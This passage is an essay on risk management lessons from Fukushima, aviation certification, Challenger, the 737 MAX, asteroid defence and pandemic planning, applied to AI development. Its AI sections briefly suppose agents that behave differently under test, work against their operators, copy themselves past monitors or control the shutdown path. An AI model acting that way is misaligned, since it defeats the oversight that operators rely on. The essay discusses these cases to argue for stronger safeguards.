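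If the chance *p* is the same every year, (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.9, and *p* is about 0.21 per cent, or 1 in 475. That is 21 times the limit on core damage. However, a tsunami could exceed the design height without melting a reactor. Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* describes the 10 per cent as the chance of a wave of 6 metres or more, which might not have reached the main buildings, 10 metres above sea level. But TEPCO had put the seawater intake buildings at only 4 metres. Even if nothing else could go wrong, the plant would have had to survive at least 20 of every 21 such waves without core damage to stay within the limit. TEPCO did not change its safety plans because of the study.

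Earlier, researchers had also found sediment layers suggesting that huge tsunamis struck the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. That is a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit on the yearly chance of core damage.

Some official figures were more comforting. Epstein reproduces a table from January 2011 showing the chance of very strong shaking at each Japanese nuclear plant within thirty years. The chance was 84 per cent for the Hamaoka plant, on another part of the coast, and 0.0 per cent for Fukushima Daiichi. Epstein assumes that 0.0 meant less than 0.05 per cent, and objects that printing a zero encourages people to believe there is no danger.

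In 2008 TEPCO made a preliminary calculation in which a 9-metre tsunami ran up the slope at the plant to more than 15 metres above sea level. It built no defences against such a wave. It told Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), about the results on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

A TEPCO spokesman told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the company had done the analysis voluntarily, assuming severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The company said it had based the analysis on a tsunami of 1896, and had no record of a similar one starting in the part of the ocean trench off Fukushima. It also said it had asked the civil engineers to review the methods. Acton and Hibbs say instead that the simulations assumed a repeat of the earthquake of 869. They think TEPCO should have followed up immediately because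 that earthquake had really happened.

TEPCO was right that the science was uncertain. In January 2011 a government-funded body repeated its forecast that an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 was 99 per cent likely off the nearby Miyagi coast within thirty years. The earthquake that struck in March released almost 180 times as much energy. But doubts about a model that predicts disaster are a reason to check it quickly, and TEPCO could have protected some of its equipment while it checked.

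### How probability became an excuse

The Japanese parliament's independent commission on the Fukushima accident interviewed 1,167 people. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), calls the accident "manmade" and its direct causes foreseeable. The commission blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government more than any individual's incompetence.

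Part of its evidence is that TEPCO misused probability. The company relied on a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was too unlikely to require defences. It also argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to use for tsunami safety, so considering defences could wait. Either argument could be made in good faith, but a company that makes both can avoid acting on any result.

Similarly, NISA told plant operators that they did not need to consider a complete loss of power because the chance was small, and then asked them to write a report explaining why. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence. NISA was also part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it let operators decide how to prepare for severe accidents. The emergency equipment they chose was sometimes weaker than the equipment for normal operation.

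The commission argued that sound managers prepare for any risk with an "undeniable probability", even if scientists have not confirmed the details. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, but the commission could have faulted TEPCO under a weaker one, because TEPCO's own researchers had published a risk estimate of about 1 in 475 a year.

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in a preface that the disaster was "Made in Japan", and blamed habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority. The commission also found that TEPCO feared new rules would interrupt its plants' operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Companies in any country may have such fears, so the disaster may hold lessons for other countries too.

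### What better preparation would have cost

The industry had received a warning eleven years earlier, when a storm in December 1999 drove water over the dikes at the Blayais plant, near Bordeaux. The water flooded two reactor units and cut off some of their power. French regulators decided that the whole method of assessing floods had failed, and ordered all 19 of the country's nuclear power stations to reassess the danger. Some raised their dikes, and all had to waterproof the rooms that contained emergency equipment. The work took seven years and cost 110 million euros, or less than 6 million euros per station.

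The work might have cost more at Fukushima, but Acton and Hibbs expected the clean-up to cost tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. If the clean-up costs $100 billion and the chance of such a tsunami is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Even at ten times the French average, TEPCO would have spent less than one year's expected loss.

Even unfinished work helped at Tokai-2, a plant about 100 miles to the south. Its owner had built a wall to protect the seawater pumps and was making the two pump pits watertight when the tsunami came. Water got into the pit where workers had not yet sealed the gaps around the pipes, and the plant lost one of its three diesel generators. The other pit stayed dry, which saved the pumps that cooled the other two generators. Acton and Hibbs believe Tokai-2 would almost certainly have lost all three without the improvements.

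When the power failed at Fukushima, workers searched the site for batteries, including those in their own cars, to get the control-room instruments working. The emergency manual was written for working instruments, and some of its diagrams were missing. At the first reactor to fail, the fuel began to melt three or four hours after the earthquake, and the instruments had not worked for much of that time. The parliamentary commission concluded that nobody could have changed the course of events by then. Acton and Hibbs argue that emergency measures have a realistic chance of working only if staff have prepared them beforehand, practised them extensively and can carry them out with what is already on site.

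All this looks easier in hindsight than it was. Acton and Hibbs say only that TEPCO "might" have predicted the tsunami if it had followed international standards, but they are more confident that a better-protected plant would have survived it. The tsunami scientists Synolakis and Kânoğlu conclude in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the planners had "grossly underestimated" the earthquake the region could produce.

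### What the courts decided

Japanese prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel overruled them. TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, went on trial for negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly elderly patients who died during or after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. The judge ruled that they could not have foreseen such a large earthquake and tsunami, World Nuclear News reports in *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The Tokyo High Court agreed in 2023.

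The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final on 5 March 2025, according to The Japan Times (2025). Katsumata had died the previous October. The case depended largely on a 2002 assessment of long-term earthquake risk. Newsday reports that the court did not consider the assessment reliable enough for TEPCO's executives to predict a tsunami of that size.

In 2022, a civil court had reached the opposite conclusion in a lawsuit by TEPCO's shareholders. The Tokyo District Court found that four former executives could have prevented the disaster if they had taken due care, and ordered them to pay the company 13 trillion yen, almost $100 billion. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* notes the inconsistency between this ruling and the criminal verdicts. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025.

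Courts have also mostly found the state not liable. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government did not owe damages to people who had fled their homes, and lower courts have followed that ruling. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some members of a group of 221 evacuees, which had sought 2.9 billion. The court rejected their claim against the government because it found that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026). That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Tokai-2, where a wall and some waterproofing made a large difference.

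The acquittals do not settle what TEPCO's engineers and managers owed the public. A criminal court decides whether to punish particular people and has good reason to require proof that they could have foreseen the harm, but a profession has to decide how to respond to a warning before anyone knows whether it is true. If engineers acted only on warnings strong enough to convict them for doing nothing, they would ignore most of the evidence that makes precautions useful. AI developers also should not expect the courts to make up for weak planning, since the TEPCO criminal case ended fourteen years after the tsunami.

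Japanese regulators still depend on companies to be honest about natural hazards. In September 2026, two senior executives at a Japanese nuclear operator resigned amid a scandal over tampering with earthquake data (Hindustan Times, *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign*, 2026).

### The American response

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC inspected every American reactor and found that some American plants were also poorly prepared. Behr (2016), in *5 years after Fukushima disaster, its lessons still speak to U.S. industry*, gives several examples. At a plant in Connecticut, a valve needed for fighting fires would have been under water in a flood the plant was supposed to withstand. A fire engine in Missouri had a hose too short to reach its water supply. Staff in Kansas could not find some of their emergency equipment and had to look it up in a computer database,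 which would not have worked in a power cut. The NRC said the plants promptly fixed these problems.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered all plants to be able to cope indefinitely without their permanently installed sources of AC power. The order depended less on forecasts than a higher sea wall would have, because a plant that can manage without those sources is better prepared for a tsunami, a tornado or a cause nobody has thought of. Companies bought portable generators and pumps, and standardised the connections so equipment from one plant would fit another. They also set up two national depots, in Memphis and near Phoenix, which can deliver more equipment within 24 hours. By 2016 the industry had spent about $4 billion on its response to Fukushima, or roughly $65 million for each of some 60 sites.

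Waiting a day for outside equipment would have been too long for the first Fukushima reactor, so plants still need their own. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, acknowledged the enormous effort but was not sure it was good enough. He wanted NRC rules and inspections to cover the portable equipment.

The NRC's staff proposed making the orders permanent and adding further requirements. On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 for a much shorter rule. They kept the requirement to cope without installed power, but dropped those on training, drills, combined emergency procedures and planning for newly recalculated floods and earthquakes. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC's "backfit" rule requires any new demand on existing plants to substantially increase the protection of the public, and the majority found no basis for saying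 that the dropped requirements would do so. The majority also said the NRC could still make individual plants deal with the new flood and earthquake estimates.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) puts the cost of the final rule at about $7.2 million for the whole industry, because plants had already done most of what it required. This supports the majority's argument, since writing existing practice into a regulation may not make anyone safer right away. The argument is less persuasive over decades, as owners and budgets change and memories of Fukushima fade. NRC inspectors had found that plants applied the industry's accident guidelines inconsistently, and they attributed this to the guidelines being voluntary. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, which left the rule's future uncertain.

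### What carries over to AI

AI developers lack most of the data that make probabilistic risk assessment work. Engineers can start a diesel generator thousands of times and count how often it fails, and next year's generators will be much like this year's. An AI company replaces its models every few months, so the failure rate of one model may be a poor guide to that of the next. Test results may also be unreliable, because some AI models behave differently when they appear to detect a test.

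Reactors obey well-understood physics too. Engineers can calculate how much heat the fuel will produce a day after shutdown, and so how much water it will need. Nobody can calculate what an AI model will try to do after more training, or put an upper limit on the harm, as the wartime physicists did by comparing energy gains and losses.

Planning is also harder when an intelligent opponent is involved. Water entered Tokai-2 through unsealed gaps that happened to be there. A hacker, or an AI agent working against its operators, might search for similar weaknesses and try them one after another. Failures that look independent in an engineer's diagram may then occur together because the attacker causes them deliberately.

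An event tree can still be useful to an AI developer without probabilities. Suppose a company relies on a monitoring program to detect if an agent tries to copy itself, on access controls to stop the copy from leaving, and on an engineer to shut the agent down. Drawing the tree might reveal that the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, or that the engineer can give the shutdown command only through a server that the agent controls. The company can fix both problems without knowing how likely they are to matter.

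The American order on power also supports preparing general responses, such as being able to disconnect an AI agent whatever has gone wrong with it. The response would have to be faster for AI, since a program can copy itself in minutes and there may be no time to send for help.

TEPCO kept finding reasons to wait even though it had an estimate from its own researchers, a worrying simulation and the example of the Blayais flood, so its worst failures had little to do with missing data or unknown physics. AI companies face similar pressures, with less reliable estimates and faster competition, so they may find it even easier to dismiss a warning. A company can make this harder by deciding before an assessment which results would require it to act, and by giving the results to a regulator immediately instead of three years later, as TEPCO did.

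Fukushima's reactors shut down correctly within moments of the earthquake, but the disaster followed because they still needed cooling. Switching off an AI system that runs a power grid or a hospital's drug pumps could also leave urgent work undone. Its operators need a tested way to do that work without it, or they may hesitate to switch it off when they should.

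## What aerospace engineering shows

Nobody can switch off an airliner in mid-flight, so its designers must make sure it keeps flying when something breaks. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires them to meet a numerical target for the worst failures but does not accept that alone as proof of safety.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA sorts failures by their effects and requires the worse ones to be rarer.

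| Category | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Too much work for the crew to cope with reliably, or a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

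The last figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10 per cent of them. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and shared the allowance equally among them:

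10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The result looks more exact than it is, since the 10 per cent was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable. The target also applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet would fly 90 million hours in total, and a failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of happening in that time. If all 100 kinds of failure were at the limit, the fleet would have nine crashes on average.

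The FAA says the figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service. European regulators plan to apply the same target to air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

### Why the number is not enough

A manufacturer must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, in force from 1988 to 2024, told designers to assume that any one part could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". The current guidance allows an exception only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure simply would not happen, and manufacturers may not use a probability calculation to make that case. The FAA also treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer shows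 that they are independent.

This rule lets engineers work with failure rates they can measure. Two independent parts that each fail once in 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. A manufacturer can measure a rate of one failure in 32,000 hours by running a few dozen parts for several months, but it could never directly measure a rate of one in a billion hours.

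Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long that would take. They considered a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. If engineers test *n* copies at once and replace any that fail, the average time until they have seen *r* failures is

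*D* = 10¹⁰ × *r* ÷ *n* hours

Seeing one failure would take 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would give a very poor estimate of the true rate.

Fixing software errors as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the last few appear so rarely. Butler and Finelli estimated that, for one program they examined, finding the last error that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. Engineers can instead run several separately written programs and compare their answers, but this is reliable enough only if the programs fail independently. Nobody can confirm that by experiment at such low failure rates. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that nobody can scientifically justify more than "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

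A claim of one in a billion therefore rests on calculations like those for nuclear plants, and on engineers' judgment. The FAA wants both, and will not accept a calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Preparing for the crash anyway

The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from its usual probability rules and requires particular design features or demonstrations instead. It does not try to calculate the probability of an evacuation, because too many different events can lead to one. The maker of a large airliner has to show that a full load of people can get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits. In a 2006 test, 873 people left an Airbus A380 in 78 seconds. The volunteers in such tests are not frightened or injured, so a real evacuation may well take longer, but the test shows whether the exits and the crew's training work.

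Engine failure is easier to quantify. American rules long required most twin-engine airliners to stay within an hour's flight of an airport, in case one engine failed. Since 1985 the FAA has let aircraft with sufficiently reliable engines fly farther away. To fly up to three hours from an airport, an aircraft needs a type of engine that averages no more than one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 hours across the world's fleet.

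At that rate, one of the two engines fails about once in 25,000 flight hours. The chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion is about 3 in 50,000. The risk of losing both is roughly 1 in 400 million per flight hour, and the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of its one-in-a-billion target. But this calculation assumes the failures are independent, and a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could make both fail. Airlines that fly these routes must therefore restrict the same mechanic from doing the same job on both engines during one visit.

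### Challenger and the managers' number

NASA's managers estimated risk much less carefully than its engineers did before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

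The record of earlier rocket flights supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it should be.

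The 24 successful shuttle flights that managers could also cite were very weak evidence of safety. Even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per flight, a run of 24 flights would have no disaster 79 per cent of the time.

On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, which was a warning sign. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the rings to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The beam has no safety factor, because it was not supposed to crack at all.

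The evening before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Witnesses told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that, during a long teleconference, a NASA official said he was "appalled" by this advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then discussed it off the line for half an hour, while two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. A senior vice-president asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation.

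The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. But Lund testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas NASA normally expected contractors to prove that they were. Feynman told Boisjoly that he could not have proved the seals would fail, because five of them held even on the fatal flight. Anyone who demands such proof will overrule nearly every warning about a rare disaster. Waiting would have caused little disruption, since Thiokol had at first suggested delaying the launch only until noon or the afternoon.

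### How far a dissenter has to go

Boisjoly did much of what an engineering code would ask. He warned his employer of the danger, and the client heard his evidence. He testified that he respected managers' right to decide once they had listened to their engineers, so he saw no point in doing more. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new position, nobody spoke up.

The objection never reached the officials in charge of the launch. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission he would not have launched if he had known. He and his superiors also did not know that a manager had formally restricted launches because of the O-rings and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The commission criticised managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of passing them on.

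The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires engineers to take such a warning to another authority, but that was hard to do from Utah late at night, with the launch set for the next morning. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA's managers, but they told him it was not his concern. He later alerted the commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. A duty to dissent is therefore of limited use unless the organisation gives dissenters a way to reach the person who makes the decision. An AI company could require that every unresolved safety objection go, in the objector's own words, to whoever approves the release.

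NASA already had a better system for the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would. It treated any error as very serious, and had found only about six. Feynman praised this work and warned against managers' suggestions to save money by cutting the tests.

### The 737 MAX and the wrong category

Boeing misclassified a hazard on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

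Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) reports that Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as "major" and asks why the company did not choose "hazardous". The FAA's limits allow a major failure to occur a hundred times as often as a hazardous one and 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, could have a major failure about ten times a year and stay within the limit.

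Whether a failure is classed as "major" or "hazardous" depends largely on whether the crew can be relied on to cope. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots in the two accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessments. It also found that the FAA had let manufacturers make such assumptions without clearly instructing them to consider how several alarms at once would affect a crew.

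A flight the day before the Lion Air crash shows how fragile the assumption was. MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day's crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before losing control, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* describes.

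The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA's weak oversight. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus, and its own employees did some of the certification work for the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The company that would pay for a stricter rating therefore had a lot of influence over it. The lowest risk estimates for the shuttle also came from people who needed the launches to continue. In both cases, a more independent judge might have rated the risk higher.

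Dissent was also harder on the 737 MAX than on Challenger, because some people may not have known what to object to. MCAS began as a fairly harmless system and became much more aggressive during development. An international review, JATR (2019), asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says Boeing never properly addressed many of the other concerns raised during the design. Engineers can object to a dangerous change only if they know about it, so a company has to repeat its hazard assessment and share the result whenever a system gains new powers.

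### Planning for an asteroid

Astronomers plan for asteroid impacts, though nobody alive has seen one destroy a city. In 1998 the US Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which could cause a global disaster. NASA reached that goal a few years late. The survey greatly reduced the estimated risk by showing that the large asteroids it found would miss the Earth for at least the next century. In 2005 Congress set a new goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half by then.

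One reason was a lack of money. NASA spent only about $4 million on this work in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, although annual funding for it passed $100 million in the 2020s. NASA has also committed about $1.2 billion to a space telescope that will search for asteroids.

NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid before anyone needed it. In September 2022, its DART mission, which cost about $325 million, deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened the orbit by about 32 minutes, compared with NASA's minimum goal of 73 seconds. A small push can be enough if it comes early, because a change in speed of 2 centimetres per second adds up to about 6,300 kilometres over ten years, roughly the Earth's radius. With one year's warning, the push would have to be ten times as strong to move the asteroid as far.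 One success does not show that the method would work on an asteroid of a different size or structure.

Two international groups, the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, have agreed in advance on when to act.

| Action | Size of asteroid | Chance of impact | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Over 10 metres | Over 1% | Any |
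| Prepare on the ground | Over 20 metres | Over 10% | Within 20 years |
| Start planning a space mission | Over 50 metres | Over 1% | Within 50 years |

The network applied these rules in late January 2025, issuing a warning when asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent. Astronomers thought the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. The estimated chance of impact rose to about 3 per cent on 18 February, then fell below 1 in 10,000 within about a week.

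The estimate could rise without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so it takes up 1.3 per cent of the line. If better measurements halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 2.6 per cent. If the next measurements leave the Earth off the line, the chance drops almost to zero. The response in this case consisted mostly of observations and meetings, which limited the wasted effort, since such alarms usually come to nothing. The groups had reserved expensive measures for a danger that persisted.

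### What AI developers could copy

An AI regulator could not derive a safety target the way the British did for Concorde, because they started from a known accident rate. AI has no such rate, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could cause a catastrophe. Testing would not solve this problem. Even if a model completed a million test tasks without a dangerous act, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, agents performing 100 million tasks a day would commit 300 dangerous acts daily.

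The rule against single failures is easier to adopt because it requires no probability estimates. For example, one stolen password should never be enough for a thief to copy a company's most dangerous model, however well the staff guard their passwords. The company would also bear the burden of showing that its safeguards are independent.

Evacuation tests offer a model for emergencies whose probability nobody can estimate. A regulator could require a company's staff to disconnect a misbehaving agent within a set time, with half of their usual tools disabled and no advance notice of which half. The result would not depend on anyone's estimate of how likely such an emergency is. The test should involve ordinary staff dealing with several alarms at once, because Boeing's assumptions about pilots failed under those conditions.

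The asteroid thresholds are harder to copy. Each new observation of an asteroid narrows its possible paths, but another year of research may not narrow estimates of AI risk, because the models keep changing. AI developers would do better to base their thresholds on things they can observe, such as a model's success at breaking into a test network. They would also need outsiders to help set those thresholds and judge the results because, unlike astronomers, who earn nothing by reporting that an asteroid will miss, an AI company could lose billions of dollars if its model is found unsafe.

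## What pandemic preparedness shows

When an asteroid alarm turns out to be false, astronomers have lost some telescope time, but a false alarm about a disease can injure people, because health officials may have to vaccinate millions before they know whether an epidemic is coming. Governments have also prepared for the wrong disease, or made sensible plans and then let them lapse.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

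In early 1976, flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most samples contained the usual strain, but in February government scientists found that some contained a swine flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. The then director of the US infectious-disease institute recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that one or two people died and that the illness was otherwise reported to be mild. Investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities.

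*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an account of what followed by two insiders, one of whom, David Sencer, then directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC). The CDC's scientists knew that people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and that flu vaccines had a good safety record. For once, they had found a new strain early enough to make a vaccine before the next flu season. But they had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the year's ordinary supply, and were about to slaughter the roosters. Without roosters, the manufacturers could not resume production for several months.

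One member of the government's vaccine committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. The consensus was to offer it to everyone, and Sencer recommended that too. A memo to the health secretary argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the campaign alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. Congress approved $137 million for it.

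In January, before the outbreak, CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines. An official in the Surgeon General's office sent it back with the note "This is not a problem." Later that year, the manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine unless the government protected them against injury claims. The government agreed, and Sencer and Millar think the dispute convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

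The campaign reached 45 million people in ten weeks. CDC monitoring then detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Early data suggested it was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases in all. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. Nobody had found the virus outside Fort Dix, and no pandemic followed.

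### Whether the campaign was a mistake

The 1918 pandemic caused about 546,000 excess deaths in the United States, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Suppose that in March 1976 the chance of a repeat was only 1 in 100, and that vaccination would have prevented half the deaths. The vaccination campaign would then have saved about 2,700 lives on average. It cost less than $500 million in 2005 money, or under $190,000 per life saved, far less than the $10 million at which US agencies now value a life. On these assumptions, the campaign was worth planning even if officials had known about the 450 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

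By October, when the injections began, the case for the campaign was weaker. Sencer and Millar point out that the 1918 virus caused an outbreak at an army base in the spring but did not spread widely until late summer, so a quiet summer in 1976 was only mildly reassuring, but by October late summer had passed too. If the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 1 in 10,000, the campaign would have saved an average of 27 lives, which is hard to weigh against 450 cases of a disorder that can paralyse people. Officials did not yet know about that danger, but they could expect that a vaccine for tens of millions of people might have side effects too rare to appear in trials.

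Officials had to order the vaccine in March because of the roosters, but they could have waited before injecting it. Sencer and Millar reply that the virus might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate, and the campaign's speed supports them. At 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating about a third of Americans would have taken 15 weeks, and a severe flu pandemic can kill hundreds of thousands of people in that time. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who advised the government, also defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Officials could have compromised by vaccinating the people most at risk and storing the rest of the vaccine.

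Making the vaccine was therefore a good decision, but offering it to everyone before the virus had reappeared is harder to defend. A new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977, but Sencer still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That is reasonable for a single alarm, but repeated overreactions may make people less willing to respond to later alarms, and the 1976 campaign did reduce public confidence in health officials.

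### Britain's plan for influenza

Forty years later, British officials took the threat of a pandemic seriously. Because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century, they put the chance of another at 3 per cent a year, which makes one more likely than not within 25 years. They thought the reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people. Yet *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

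The government's risk assessments included a worst case for pandemic flu and another for any other new infectious disease.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic flu | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The figures for other diseases came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that caused one confirmed infection in Britain. The expert committee behind the figures had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger outbreak. By mid-2022, Covid-19 had contributed to about 200,000 deaths in the UK, a thousand times the 2019 figure.

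That is still only a quarter of the deaths in the flu scenario, so officials had imagined a large enough disaster. But in their 2011 strategy they assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The country therefore had no large-scale system for testing and tracing people, and no plan for a lockdown. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this assumption was a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months when the pandemic began, and had not changed it.

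Hallett accepts that flu was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, but she criticizes officials for treating one scenario as representative of all pandemics.

### What the exercises found

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic. It showed that Britain's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", especially in hospitals and social care. The exercise was set in the pandemic's seventh week, so participants did not practise stopping the disease early.

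A smaller rehearsal that February, Exercise Alice, came closer to what happened in 2020. It dealt with MERS, another coronavirus disease, and the participants discussed quarantine, protective equipment and expanding testing. They also asked how South Korea had handled an outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced a list of 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, but the health department did not assign them to anyone and never completed the paper.

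Ministers set up a board with a 2018 deadline for fixing the problems Cygnus had exposed. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government was moving staff to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Hallett thinks the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Two former ministers argued that the Brexit work also helped the pandemic response, because the government had hired about 15,000 people it could move to it.

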